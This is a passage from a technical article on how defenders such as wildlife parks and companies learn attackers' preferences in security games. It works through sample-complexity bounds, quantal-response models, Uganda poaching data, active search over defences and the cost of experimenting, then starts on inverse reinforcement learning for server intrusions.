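|---|---|---|---|
| SUQR | log n | 7.5 million | 9.1 million |
| Generalised SUQR | n log n | 22 million | 265 million |
| Any smooth response | n^(n+1)/αⁿ | about 4 × 10¹⁴ | more than 10²³² |

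### Why 22 million is not a planning figure

For generalised SUQR with 10 targets, the factor 576M²/α² is 230,400. The grid has 9,600 values for each of the 10 numbers, which gives about 7 × 10³⁹ models, but the natural logarithm of that count is only 92. The other terms bring it to 97, and multiplying 97 by 230,400 gives about 22 million attacks.

No park will ever record 22 million attacks, and none would need to, because the bound is loose. The 576 comes from a general theorem about learning with any loss function, and M² allows for the most extreme losses on every attack. The bound also assumes that the error falls like 1/√N, but it falls faster when the model is right. For logistic regression, Chardon and colleagues give the classical large-sample result that, with probability 1 − δ, the excess log-loss is at most about (d + 2 ln(1/δ))/N. The same theory covers choices among many targets,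 and it gives 32 attacks when there are 10 numbers to estimate and α and δ are unchanged.

Thirty-two is too optimistic, because the formula applies to large samples and the maximum-likelihood estimate may not exist after only 32 attacks. But for normally distributed features, Chardon and colleagues prove that the excess loss follows this faster rate, up to a constant, once there are enough data for the estimate to exist reliably. If generalised SUQR is roughly right, the number of attacks a defender must observe is probably much closer to 32 than to 22 million.

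The slow rate isn't purely a product of the proof, though. Chardon and colleagues cite a lower bound for features that are assumed only to be bounded in size. In the worst case, no method that returns a logistic model can beat 1/√N until N is exponential in the largest possible utility gap. Sinha and colleagues' bound has to hold for every source of defences, including those where learning is this slow.

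The bound is more useful for comparing situations. A park that doubles the number of sites it distinguishes needs slightly more than twice the data under generalised SUQR and hardly any more under standard SUQR. A park with hundreds of sites and a few hundred attacks therefore has a strong reason to describe its sites by shared features.

### Poachers in Uganda and players online

Sinha and colleagues tested their models on records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, which they divided into 2,423 cells of one square kilometre. Rangers had logged 40,611 observations, and the data included 655 attacks by poachers in 2012. They split the data into training and test sets 100 times and reported the error that 99 of the 100 splits stayed below. The table gives this error for standard SUQR when it predicted only whether poachers would attack a cell. The last column shows what the error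 would have been if it had declined from the first figure at a strict 1/√N rate.

| Share of the data used | Error | Strict 1/√N decline |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| 50% | 2.38 | 1.99 |
| 75% | 2.18 | 1.62 |
| 100% | 1.80 | 1.41 |

Random guessing had an error of 6.3 with a quarter of the data, so the model had learned something. Sinha and colleagues report that the errors fit a 1/√N curve well (r² = 0.97). But the error fell more slowly than 1/√N, which would have halved it with four times the data. A curve that falls towards about 1.0 fits these four points better than one that falls towards zero. Sinha and colleagues forecast that two more years of data, at 655 attacks a year, would reduce the error only from 1.8 to 1.64.

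One would expect the error to level off above zero if SUQR is not quite the right model or if the records are poor, and both are likely here. The rangers could not patrol everywhere, so they missed some attacks. The animal counts were incomplete, and the researchers had to estimate the true coverage from patrol records.

In a harder test, the models had to predict the number of attacks in each cell. With all the data, the error was 2.9 for standard SUQR, 2.47 for generalised SUQR and 2.15 for the smooth model. The more flexible models did better, even though their bounds on the data needed are higher. Generalised SUQR has 2,423 parameters to estimate from 655 attacks, and the smooth model is far more flexible still. The bounds are upper limits, so a flexible model can do well with less data. Sinha and colleagues conclude that poachers' behaviour may be more complicated than SUQR can express.

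The smooth model did worse than SUQR on data from an online game. Players on Mechanical Turk faced 16 defences, with about 40 attacks against each, every one by a different person. The researchers fitted the models to 11 of the defences and tested them on the other five. They suggest that the sample was too small for the smooth model, or that players behave more simply than poachers. But the game produced about 640 attacks, almost as many as in Uganda, so the total alone can't explain the difference.

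Another possible reason is that the game tested the models on defences they had never seen, while the Uganda splits appear to have drawn training and test data from the same year's patrols. The smooth model handles new defences awkwardly. It first finds the most likely log-odds at each recorded defence, then calculates K, the steepest slope between any two of them. For a new defence, it takes the log-odds at each recorded defence, adds K times the distance from that defence to the new one, and uses the smallest result.

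Suppose the log-odds of an attack on A were 1 when A's coverage was 0.2 and 0.5 when it was 0.4, with coverage elsewhere unchanged. K is then 2.5. For coverage of 0.6, the smooth model predicts 0.5 + 2.5 × 0.2 = 1, so a heavier patrol appears to attract attackers. A straight line through the same two points gives 0. The smooth model can therefore predict poachers' response to new patrols badly even when it best describes what they did under past ones.

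When SUQR describes an attacker wrongly, the more flexible smooth model predicts the attacker better, given enough data. Sinha and colleagues simulated attackers who respond to the square of coverage, and the smooth model outperformed SUQR with 500 or more samples.

### Recovering the utilities from three defences

Haghtalab and colleagues assume quantal response with β = 1. Write c_i for target i's starting value and s_i for its sensitivity to coverage. Only differences in utility matter, so they set c_n to zero for the last target, n. Let G_i(p) be the log-odds ln(P_i/P_n) of an attack on target i rather than target n when the defence is p. Then

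G_i(p) = c_i + s_i p_i − s_n p_n

These log-odds depend only on the coverages of targets i and n. Plotted against those two coverages, they form a plane, and three points determine a plane unless they lie on one line, so three defences are enough for any number of targets. Each attack contributes to the estimates for all the targets because it changes all the frequencies.

To find the plane, take three defences p, q and r and subtract the equations for q and r from the one for p, which removes c_i:

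s_i(p_i − q_i) − s_n(p_n − q_n) = G_i(p) − G_i(q)

s_i(p_i − r_i) − s_n(p_n − r_n) = G_i(p) − G_i(r)

Eliminating s_i then gives

s_n = [(p_i − r_i)(G_i(p) − G_i(q)) − (p_i − q_i)(G_i(p) − G_i(r))] / D_i

D_i = (p_i − q_i)(p_n − r_n) − (p_n − q_n)(p_i − r_i)

Either of the two earlier equations now gives s_i, and the formula for G_i(p) gives c_i. The defender repeats this for each target but needs to find s_n only once.

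For the three sites, let C be the reference. The table shows the attacks that the true utilities produce under three defences.

| Defence | Coverage of A, B, C | Share of attacks on A, B, C | ln(P_A/P_C) | ln(P_B/P_C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 43.3%, 39.1%, 17.6% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| q | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 72.4%, 17.8%, 9.8% | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| r | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 54.3%, 40.2%, 5.4% | 2.3 | 2.0 |

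The log-odds of A against C give two equations:

0.3s_A + 0.1s_C = −1.1

0.2s_A + 0.4s_C = −1.4

Their solution is s_A = −3 and s_C = −2. Under p, 0.9 = c_A − 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.2, so c_A = 2. For B, the difference between p and q gives −0.2s_B + 0.1s_C = 0.2, so s_B = −2, and then c_B = 1. These values match the attacker's true utilities, which are 2 − 3x for A, 1 − 2x for B and −2x for C. The defender now knows how the attacker would respond to any division of the patrol, even though none of the three defences is close to the best one.

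### With a realistic number of attacks

A defender sees a limited number of attacks, not exact frequencies. When the defender observes N attacks against a defence, the variance of the log-odds of A against C is about 1/(N P_A) + 1/(N P_C). With these three defences, the formula for the slope at C simplifies to

s_C = G_A(p) + 2G_A(q) − 3G_A(r)

The true value of s_C is −2. With 200 attacks observed against each defence, the standard error of its estimate is about 1.1, so a defender who has observed 600 attacks in total could barely rule out that patrols at C have no effect. With 20,000 attacks against each defence, the standard error falls to about 0.11.

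More than three-quarters of the variance comes from defence r. Under r, the patrol spends 60% of its time at site C, so only about 11 of the 200 attacks go there, and the formula multiplies the log-odds by three. Fitting all the attacks at once by maximum likelihood also uses the information about s_C in the B–C equations, which lowers the standard error slightly, to about 0.93 with 200 attacks per defence.

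Forecasts can be much more accurate than the estimates of the slopes. The best defence in the example, with coverage of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, equals 1.5p − 0.5r. The log-odds are linear in coverage, so they combine with the same weights. The log-odds of A against B are 0.1 under p and 0.3 under r, so the forecast log-odds under the best defence are 1.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0, an even split between the two sites. With 200 attacks per defence, the standard error of this forecast is only about 0.25. The defender would expect A to receive between 38% and 62% of the attacks on A and B, even though it hardly knows how patrols affect C.

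### The terms of the bound

The theorem of Haghtalab and colleagues gives the number of attacks needed against each of the three defences, up to a constant factor, as

N = (1/ρ) × (1/(ενλ))² × ln(n/δ)

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| ε | Largest error allowed in any target's utility, at any coverage | The defender's choice |
| ρ | Lowest probability of an attack on any target under the three defences | 0.054 |
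| ν | Smallest difference in any target's coverage between two of the defences | 0.1 |
| λ | Smallest size of D_i, ignoring its sign, for any target | 0.1 |
| δ | Chance of failure | The defender's choice |

The first step of the proof is to estimate the attack frequencies. The defender needs about ln(n/δ)/(ρη²) observations to measure the probability of every attack to within a small relative error η, because only about ρN of N attacks hit the rarest target. An error of η in the frequencies causes an error of about the same size in the log-odds. Solving the equations then requires dividing by D_i and by differences such as p_i − q_i, which magnifies the error by up to 1/(νλ). To keep the final error below ε, η must be on the order of ενλ.

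λ has a simple geometric meaning. For each target, plot the three defences as points, with the coverage of that target on one axis and the coverage of the reference target on the other. D_i is twice the area of the triangle they form. If the third defence were halfway between p and q, with coverage of 0.35, 0.4 and 0.25, the triangle would have no area. The log-odds there are simply the average of those under p and q, so the defender would learn nothing new about the slopes.

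The number of targets, n, appears directly only inside a logarithm, but it also affects ρ, which can be at most 1/n. The bound therefore grows at least as fast as n log n, like Sinha and colleagues' bound for generalised SUQR, and is just as loose. With the constants from the proof, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, it would require more than 200 billion attacks against each defence in the three-site example, while the standard errors above suggest that about 4,000 would be enough.

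The dependence on ρ is a practical problem for parks. Poachers made 655 attacks in the 2,423 cells of Queen Elizabeth National Park, so at least 1,768 cells had none. The log-odds for a cell without attacks are minus infinity, so the equations have no usable solution. To use the three-defence method, a park would have to merge its cells into a few large zones. It could instead assume that all cells share the same feature weights, and would then need fewer defences and fewer attacks.

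Haghtalab and colleagues also allow for utilities that curve as coverage rises. If each utility is a polynomial of degree k in the target's own coverage, 2k + 1 defences are enough, so a quadratic takes five. But their result requires some of the defences to keep one target's coverage exactly the same while changing every other target's, which historical patrols would rarely do. For any smooth utility with a slope of at most K, they approximate the curve by a polynomial of degree 12K/ε. With K = 3 and ε = 0.5, that means 145 defences, and the number of attacks needed against each grows exponentially with K/ε.

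Even this result avoids the nⁿ growth in Sinha and colleagues' bound for smooth responses. Haghtalab and colleagues assume that a target's utility depends only on its own coverage, so the defender has to learn n curves with one input each. Sinha and colleagues let every target's appeal depend on the whole defence. Poaching probably falls between the two models, since a patrol at one site may well deter someone who has to walk past it to reach another.

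### Tests with simulated and human attackers

Haghtalab and colleagues tested the equations on simulated attackers choosing among 8, 12 or 16 targets protected by three guards. They drew 50 random sets of slopes and starting values, and for each set generated 20 groups of three clearly different defences. They then estimated the utilities using 500 to 10,000 attacks per defence and checked the predictions on 1,000 new random defences.

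With more than 2,000 attacks against each defence, the largest error in the predicted attack probabilities across targets was at most 0.02 on average. This is far fewer attacks than the theorem requires. Haghtalab and colleagues consider it realistic because rangers in some areas find over a thousand snares a year. But at a thousand a year, observing 2,000 attacks against each of three defences would take six years, and poachers' preferences would have to stay the same throughout. Each snare would also have to be a separate decision, and a poacher who sets 50 snares on one trip has made something closer to one choice than to 50. With 16 targets, the average probability of an attack is about 0.06, so an error of 0.02 at one target can be a third of the typical value.

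Prediction error declined much more slowly as attacks accumulated when the researchers picked the three defences uniformly at random instead of making sure they differed. The average value of λν fell from 0.498 to 0.045 with 8 targets, and from 0.147 to 0.017 with 16. Since N depends on 1/(λν)², the theorem implies that a drop from 0.498 to 0.045 requires about 120 times as many attacks.

For human attackers, the researchers used data from two earlier sets of experiments. One had 8 targets and 22 payoff structures (sets of rewards and penalties), and the other had about 25 targets and 8 payoff structures. Players had faced five defences for each payoff structure. The researchers fitted the model once to the three defences with the largest λν and once to the three with the smallest, then compared the probability each fitted model gave to the attacks against all five.

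| Data | Payoff structures | More varied defences gave the better fit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 targets | 22 | 19 |
| About 25 targets | 8 | 7 |

Haghtalab and colleagues ran no significance tests because the data were limited. If the two choices of defences were equally good and the payoff structures were independent, a result of 19 or more out of 22 would happen about once in 2,300 times. So the advice to use clearly different defences seems to hold for people as well as for simulated attackers. The comparison doesn't show that either fit was good. Each game had only 30 to 50 attacks, and with 25 targets the model has 49 numbers to estimate.

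### Many defences or few?

Sinha and colleagues recommend collecting attacks against "a variety of mixed strategies" rather than many attacks against a few, because a model can satisfy a PAC guarantee by predicting attacks accurately against poor defences, which may not help the defender find a good one. The published version of their paper calls this a mismatch between the guarantee that learning provides and the one that planning requires. To derive a guarantee on the defender's own utility, they have to assume that the records include defences close to the best one.

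Haghtalab and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from their theorem and suggest dividing historical data into only a few defences with many attacks against each. Their theorem also leads to a guarantee on the defender's utility. Wu and colleagues extend the three-defence result to general leader–follower games, and they also contrast recovering the attacker's payoffs with a guarantee that depends on the distribution of the data.

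The papers' results differ because they rest on different assumptions about the attacker. Haghtalab and colleagues assume that each utility is exactly linear in coverage, so attacks under any three well-separated defences reveal the response to all others. For their guarantee, Sinha and colleagues assume only that responses change smoothly as the defence changes. An attack then reveals something about the response to similar defences but very little about distant ones, so the defender needs records of attacks under defences similar to any it might want to use.

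If the linear form is wrong, more attacks against the same three defences won't help. Suppose A's utility is 2 − 3x², where x is its coverage, and the defender has seen the attacker's responses to coverage of 0.2 and 0.5, with the other utilities known. With unlimited data, the defender would learn the true values at those two points, 1.88 and 1.25. A straight line through them predicts a utility of 0.41 at coverage of 0.9, but the true value is −0.43, so the defender would overestimate the odds of an attack on A by a factor of 2.3.

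But assuming only smoothness is unworkable with more than a few targets. If a single patrol divides its time in steps of a tenth, there are 66 possible defences for three targets and 92,378 for ten. No defender can try all of these, or even something close to most of them. Sinha and colleagues accept that the defender may be able to leave out regions it already knows to be bad, but that requires some prior knowledge of the attacker.

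A sensible compromise is to use the linear model and keep some data for checking it. In the example, the utilities recovered from p, q and r predict that under an even split of the patrol, 59% of attacks will go to A, 30% to B and 11% to C. The park can test this prediction by trying an even split. If the attacks differ from the prediction by more than sampling error, the linear form is wrong or the attackers have changed. Such a check is most useful near the defence the park intends to adopt, because a model that is accurate under an even split can still fail when one site gets 90% of the patrol's time.

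Another difficulty with old records is that they show where rangers went each day, not the probabilities behind their choices. Someone has to decide which days belong to the same defence, and the need to estimate coverage accurately favours a few long periods. Haghtalab and colleagues suggest treating all the patrols of one winter as a single defence. If rangers visited a site on 27 of 90 days, its estimated coverage is 0.30 with a standard error of about 0.05, half the smallest difference in coverage between the three defences in the example. Splitting the winter into three months would give the defender more defences to compare, but would raise the standard error for each to about 0.08.

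## Does it help to choose which defences the attacker faces?

A defender that experiments can choose each defence based on the attacker's responses to earlier ones, instead of relying on whatever variation its old patrols happen to contain. It also knows the true coverage because it chose that coverage itself. The amount of data this saves depends mostly on how often the attacker errs, and is greatest when the attacker never does.

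### Finding where the attacker switches

Suppose the attacker chooses among sites A, B and C and always plays a best response. The patrol stays away from C, spends a share x of its time at A and the rest at B. A is then worth 2 − 3x to the attacker, B is worth 2x − 1 and C is worth 0. The attacker goes to A at x = 0 and to B at x = 1, so it must switch at some x in between. The defender tries x = 0.5 and sees an attack on A, so the switch point is above 0.5. It then tries 0.75 and sees an attack on B, so the switch point is between 0.5 and 0.75. Each attack halves the interval, and ten attacks narrow it to between 0.5996 and 0.6006. The true switch point is 0.6, which is also the best defence in this example.

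Another search, with no patrols at B, finds that the attacker also switches when A has coverage of ⅓ and C has the rest. The two points fix the line along which A and B are equally attractive:

1 − 3x_A + 2x_B = 0

The attacker goes to A on one side of the line and to B on the other. Up to a common scale, the defender now knows the gap between the two sites' starting values and how sensitive each site's value is to coverage. It has learned very little about C. The attacker would choose C only if coverage were at least ⅔ at A and at least ½ at B. One patrol can't supply that much, so no experiment could make this attacker go to C.

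A target's best-response region is the set of defences under which the attacker picks that target. The search for boundaries between these regions goes back to Letchford and colleagues. Their method tries random defences until two of them draw different responses, then searches between those two for a point on a boundary. It repeats the search along short lines around that point until it has the m − 1 points needed to fix the whole boundary, where m is the number of possible guard deployments.

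In a security game, m can be enormous. If each of 20 guards can stand at either of two targets, there are about a million deployments but only 40 targets. The method in *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* therefore searches over the coverage probabilities instead. The defender works out the best defence on the assumption that the attacker will stick to targets it has already attacked, and tries it. If the attacker picks a new target, the defender has found a point in a new region and extends the search. If not, it can stop, because the best defence overall also leads to an attack on a known target. The number of attacks this takes is at most of order

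n^6.5 × (ln(n/(εδ)) + L)

where ε is the loss the defender will accept and L measures how many digits it takes to write down the payoffs. *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* reduced the order to n³L. With ten targets, the leading factor drops from about 3 million to 1,000.

### Regions too small to find

These bounds hold only if every region is reasonably large. *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* gives an extreme example, a game in which an attack on any target but one would be very harmful, and the attacker picks the harmless target only under one exact set of coverages. No search can get close to the best defence in that game. Larger regions can also be hard to find. If a region covers a tenth of the range in each of ten directions, it fills one ten-billionth of the space, and a defender trying defences at random would need about ten billion attempts to find it.

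In a security game, the defender can make any target more tempting by lowering its coverage, but in a general Stackelberg game, one defender action may change the appeal of all the attacker's options at once. *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* proves that, in the worst case, the number of attacks the defender must observe in a general Stackelberg game grows exponentially in either the number of defender actions or the number of attacker actions.

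The same paper has an algorithm that matches this limit, but Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024) found in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* that the algorithm depends on assumptions a real defender could not rely on. One is that an indifferent attacker breaks ties the way the algorithm needs. Others rule out very small regions, boundaries that coincide and too many boundaries meeting at one point. Even when these all hold, the algorithm can fail because a search ends at the edge of the space of defences. It can also start from a random defence so close to a boundary that the number of halvings becomes exponential in L.

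Their own algorithm handles ties by testing a defence just inside each corner of a suspected region instead of the corner itself. It draws its random defences from a finite grid. A finer grid makes the algorithm less likely to get stuck but lengthens every search. Once an interval is short enough, the algorithm picks the only fraction inside it with a small enough denominator, which gives the boundary exactly. In the three-site example, 3/5 is the only fraction in the final interval with a denominator of 200 or less.

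With m defender actions, n attacker actions and a chance of failure δ, Bacchiocchi and colleagues need a number of attacks of order

n² × (m⁷ L ln(1/δ) + C(m+n, m))

apart from logarithmic factors. C(m+n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from m + n, and it limits how many corners a region can have. It is 20 when m and n are both 3, about 185,000 when both are 10, and about 138 billion when both are 20. The repair makes the method sound, but it can't remove the exponential growth.

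All these searches also work only if every response is correct. After one error, the defender discards the half of the interval that contains the switch, and later attacks can't restore it. A quantal responder with β = 10 goes to A 98.7% of the time at x = 0.5, but at the fifth step, where x = 0.594, it picks the better site only 54% of the time.

### Attackers of several unknown kinds

A park or a company usually faces more than one attacker. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) models this by drawing the attacker's type at random from a fixed population in each round. The defender knows neither the types' payoffs nor how common each type is. The paper measures the defender's success by regret, the total utility the defender loses over all rounds compared with using the best defence from the start.

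If the defender sees only which action each attacker took, regret can reach the order of 2^(2L), even with a fixed small number of actions and types. To prove this, Bollini and colleagues construct about 2^(2L) games. Each has its own small region of defences in which every attacker type takes the one action that benefits the defender. Outside that region, the defender sees the same responses in every game, so it can't use binary search and must try the regions one by one. With 32-bit payoffs (L = 32), 2^(2L) is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A defender testing a billion defences a second would need almost 600 years to test that many.

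This bound is a worst case, built from attackers whose preferences completely hide the good region. It falls to the order of 1,000 when payoffs have only five bits. The bound still rules out any general guarantee for a defender who can't tell attackers apart.

If the defender learns each attacker's type after the round, regret grows as √T over T rounds, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the average regret per round. In each stage, the algorithm estimates how common each type is, ignores the rarest, and maps the regions of the others with a version of the single-attacker method. It then drops every defence now shown to be clearly worse than the best and repeats with half the tolerance. Something like this could work for a company that can attribute intrusions to particular groups, but not for a park that can't tell who set the snares it finds.

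Balcan, Fragkia and Harris (2025), in *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games*, assume that the defender knows the payoffs of every attacker type and sees some information beforehand, such as camera footage, that determines which type will arrive. They show that predicting the type can be much harder than defending well. In one of their games, no learner can limit its number of wrong predictions, yet the defender needs to learn nothing, because the same defence is best against both types whenever they are hard to tell apart.

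### What mistakes reveal

In a game from Wu and colleagues, the defender's bold action earns 1.1 if the attacker picks the better option and −99 if it picks the worse one. The defender's cautious action earns 0.9 and 100 respectively. In the table, the value of the worse option varies, while the better one is worth 1 and β = 7.6.

| Value of the worse option | How often the attacker picks it | Defender's average, bold action | Defender's average, cautious action |
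|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 32% | −30.8 | 32.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.2% | −1.1 | 3.1 |
| 0 | 0.05% | 1.05 | 0.95 |

A perfect attacker would behave identically in all three cases, and the bold action would be best in each. With β = 7.6, the cases differ, and so do the attack frequencies. If the worse option is worth 0.9, the chance of seeing 20 attacks without a mistake is about 1 in 2,000, so the defender would soon discover the danger.

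To recover all the attacker's payoffs in a general game, the defender can use each of its m actions on its own for a while. Let v_ij be the attacker's utility from option j when the defender takes action i. The log-odds of option j against option n are then β(v_ij − v_in), so the frequencies observed under each action give one row of the payoff table directly. Any m linearly independent mixtures of actions would also work if the defender knew the exact frequencies. With estimated frequencies, solving the equations for similar mixtures can magnify the errors without limit, and using one action at a time avoids this. (In a security game, the linear form of the utilities means that three defences are enough.)

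When the defender sees only individual attacks, Wu and colleagues show that their method needs a number of order

m ln(mn/δ) / (ρε²)

where ρ is the probability of the attacker's rarest response. As in the three-defence bound, ε is the relative error allowed in each frequency, and here it leads to an average error of about ε/β in the utilities. With ten actions on each side, ρ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 150,000 attacks.

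In simulations, Wu and colleagues compared ten single-action defences with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 random defences, using the same total number of responses. The single-action defences gave much better estimates, especially for low values of β. This may be because they differed more from one another, rather than because there were fewer of them. A random mixture of ten actions rarely puts much weight on any one action, so the random defences were probably far more alike.

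### When mistakes become rare

In the formula, a higher β helps by making the log-odds larger relative to the sampling error. But it also makes the rarest response rarer, which eventually matters much more. The table shows how many attacks it takes to estimate a utility gap of 1, the largest possible on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard error of 0.1.

| β | Chance of picking the worse option | Attacks needed |
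|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 2.6 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 1 in 3.7 | 510 |
| 2 | 1 in 8.4 | 240 |
| 4 | 1 in 56 | 350 |
| 8 | 1 in 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 16 | 1 in 9 million | 3.5 million |

Wu and colleagues cite experimental values of β for people that range from 4, which is nearly the easiest case, to 16, which is hopeless. But small gaps are still easy to measure. When β = 16, about 280 attacks are enough to estimate a gap of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.01.

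A defender facing a fairly rational attacker should therefore look for defences that make the options close in value. In a variant of Wu and colleagues' method, when nearly all the responses to a defence fall on one option, the defender replaces that defence with one halfway between it and a random mixture. This improved the estimates in their simulations with more rational attackers, but accuracy still fell as β rose further. In the limit of perfect rationality, only the boundaries between regions carry any information, so the defender again has to search for them.

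Wu and colleagues describe bounded rationality as a blessing for the learner, comparing their own count with the exponential worst case for a perfect attacker. In small games, however, learning from a perfect attacker can take fewer attacks. Ten attacks by a perfect attacker located the switch between A and B to within 0.001. With an attacker who errs (β = 1), a standard error of 0.001 would take about 225,000 attacks near the switch, even if the defender already knew the sensitivities. But the defender could learn what C is worth only from the attacker who errs.

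### Asking about one pair at a time

If the attacker's preferences are linear and the defender can offer any pair of options, the defender can search over the weights directly. Ge and colleagues again assume that the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. With two features, animals and access, the only unknown is the weight w on animals. The defender first offers a choice between a site with 0.5 more animals and one with 0.5 better access. If the attacker picks the site with more animals, w is above 0.5, and the defender next offers 0.25 more animals against 0.75 better access to test whether w is above 0.75.

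With d features there are d − 1 unknowns, and the defender halves the range of each in turn. To get within a distance ε of the true weights, it needs to narrow each range to 2ε/√(d − 1), so the number of error-free choices is of order

d ln(√d/ε)

For 20 features and ε = 0.05, active search takes about six halvings for each of 19 unknowns, or 114 choices. Each extra decimal place of accuracy takes only three or four more choices per feature. Passive data may never separate the features, and even when the data are well spread, the number of choices needed grows in proportion to 1/ε.

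To handle attackers who make mistakes, Ge and colleagues repeat every question and take the majority answer. If the vote is nearly tied, they conclude that the weights lie near the boundary they are testing and move on to the next unknown. They correctly prove that the number of choices needed stays polynomial under logistic noise. They also state that this number is much lower than for passive maximum likelihood, but their own formula doesn't support that claim.

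The proof needs a number of repetitions of order 1/(p − ½)², where p is the chance of a correct answer when the utility gap is ε/√(d − 1). For a small gap x, the logistic function is

1/(1 + exp(−x)) ≈ ½ + x/4

so p − ½ is about ε/(4√(d − 1)), and the repetitions number about 16(d − 1)/ε² for each question. Multiplying by the number of questions gives a total of order d²/ε², apart from logarithms. Well-spread passive data need about d/ε². Active search by majority vote is therefore worse by a factor of about d.

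Ge and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because, in the logistic case, they replace 1/(p − ½)² with a term that stays close to 1. They also compare the number of choices active learning needs to reach a distance of ε with the number passive learning needs to reach a squared distance of ε, which is a much looser target. With 20 features and ε = 0.05, the corrected formula gives about 14 million choices before any allowance for confidence.

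Majority voting wastes information. Votes of 80 to 20 and 51 to 49 can lead to the same answer, although the first indicates a much larger utility gap. But even a better method would not give the defender the claimed advantage from choosing the defences. Fisher information measures how much an observation can reveal about unknown parameters, and here one choice contributes p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ, where Δ is the difference in features. If each feature differs by at most 1, the diagonal entries of this matrix add up to at most d/4, so any unbiased estimate from N choices has an expected squared error of at least 4d/N. For 20 features and a root-mean-square error of 0.05, the defender needs at least 32,000 choices, however well the pairs are picked. Passively observed choices can come close to this bound if their features are uncorrelated.

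Active selection still helps when passive data are bad. If density and coverage have a correlation of 0.99 in the old records, offering pairs in which they vary independently cuts the data needed to estimate each weight about 50-fold. Active selection also helps when the attacker is very rational, with β well above √d/ε. The attacker then chooses consistently even when the gap between options is the smallest that matters, so the search works almost as if there were no noise.

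A park can't create a site with exactly 0.25 more animals, and coverage is the only feature it can change quickly. A company has more control over the features because it can set up decoy machines with the ones it chooses.

### Picking the most informative defence

A defender can also use Fisher information to choose which defence to try next. Suppose two sites differ only in coverage, and the attacker puts a weight of −10 on coverage, about what Nguyen and colleagues estimated for online players. If the sites' coverage differs by 0.01, the attacker chooses almost at random, and it takes about 40,000 attacks to estimate the weight with a standard error of 1. If one site has full coverage and the other has none, the attacker practically never picks the guarded site, and the same precision takes about 22,000 attacks. The best difference is 0.24, which takes about 230 attacks. The defender can't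 calculate the best difference without knowing the weight, so it has to start with a guess at the weight and revise it.

Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, turn this into a repeated procedure. The defender estimates the attacker's parameters by maximum likelihood, picks the action with the most Fisher information under that estimate, observes the response and updates the estimate. With several parameters, the information is a matrix, and the defender has to decide which summary of it to maximise. Chen and colleagues try three:

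- The determinant, which shrinks the overall volume of uncertainty.
- The smallest eigenvalue, which improves the estimate in the direction where it is worst.
- The sum of the diagonal entries, which they describe as equivalent to minimising total variance.

That equivalence doesn't hold in general. A defence that provides 10 units of information about one weight and none about a second has a higher sum than one that provides 4 about each, but it leaves the second weight unknown.

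The estimates provably converge on the true parameters. In 50 simulated runs of 20 rounds, with three unknown parameters, all three versions gave less variable estimates than random actions.

The proof assumes that any two different sets of parameters would lead to different behaviour under every defender action. This is reasonable in the simulations, where the follower responds with a pair of continuous numbers, but not in a security game, where attackers with different preferences can behave identically under one fixed defence. In the main version of the theory, the defender settles on a single most informative action, which would leave a park unable to tell such attackers apart. The park would need to choose a set of defences that are informative together.

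### The cost of experimenting

Every experiment exposes real targets to real attacks. If the attacker is the perfect one from the start of this section, and the attacker's gain counts as the defender's loss, the first two trials are the most harmful. The defender starts the search by always patrolling B and then always patrolling A. The attacker gains 2 and then 1, compared with 0.2 under the best defence, so the defender loses an extra 1.8 and 0.8. The ten halvings that follow add only about 0.8 of extra loss in total, because the best defence lies on the boundary that the search is closing in on.

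Measuring a noisy attacker leads to greater losses because the defender has to use poor defences for longer. With β = 1, the average loss per attack is 0.14 when coverage is 0.6, 0.4 and 0. It rises to 0.70 over the three defences p, q and r that recovered the utilities earlier, and to 1.30 under three extreme defences, where the patrol spends a third of the experiment entirely at each site. But each attack under the extreme defences gives more information. Using only the log-odds of A against C, 2,000 attacks under each extreme defence give a standard error of 0.21 for C's sensitivity to coverage, compared with 0.34 for p, q and r. The extreme defences therefore need only about 37% as many attacks for the same accuracy, and their total extra loss is about a quarter lower. They can be the better choice if the defender can bear the higher loss per attack during the experiment.

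Chen and colleagues build the cost into the choice of action. In each round, their defender minimises

expected cost − r × information

where r starts high and fades to zero. In the version they simulate, r also drops to almost nothing once the estimate stops moving much. Over 300 runs of 100 rounds, this defender got closer to the best action in the early rounds than one that simply acted on its current estimate. Later the two did about equally well. The defender who never explored on purpose still learned, because in this game every action reveals something about all the parameters. A park that never varied its patrols could not count on that. Chen and colleagues also leave open how well their method performs after any given number of rounds.

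The losses depend on how much damage a single attack can do. *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* calls experimenting questionable when the attacker is a terrorist but perfectly reasonable for routine operations against smugglers. Experimenting also takes time. If poachers take a month to notice a new patrol pattern, even a ten-step search lasts most of a year, and attacks while they are adjusting partly reflect the old pattern. Moving faster is risky too, because a learner that acts more quickly on individual responses has to be more robust to responses that are not the attacker's best (*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, 2022).

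## What changes when an attack is a sequence of decisions?

An intruder on a company's server makes many choices, and some of them make sense only as preparation for others. Gaining administrator rights may be slow and risk detection, but it can be worthwhile for the files it gives access to. A defender who analysed that step in isolation could conclude that intruders value it for its own sake. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) avoids this mistake by allowing for planning, but it also leaves many more explanations for the same observed actions.

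### An intrusion as a decision process

A Markov decision process consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for each action in each state. The next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the attacker got there. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards, so at γ = 0.9 a reward is worth 10% less for each step it is delayed.

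In a small example, the intruder has ordinary user access to a server, has full control of it ("root" access), or is gone. Loot is the value of the files an action copies. Noise is 1 for an action likely to leave evidence and 0 otherwise.

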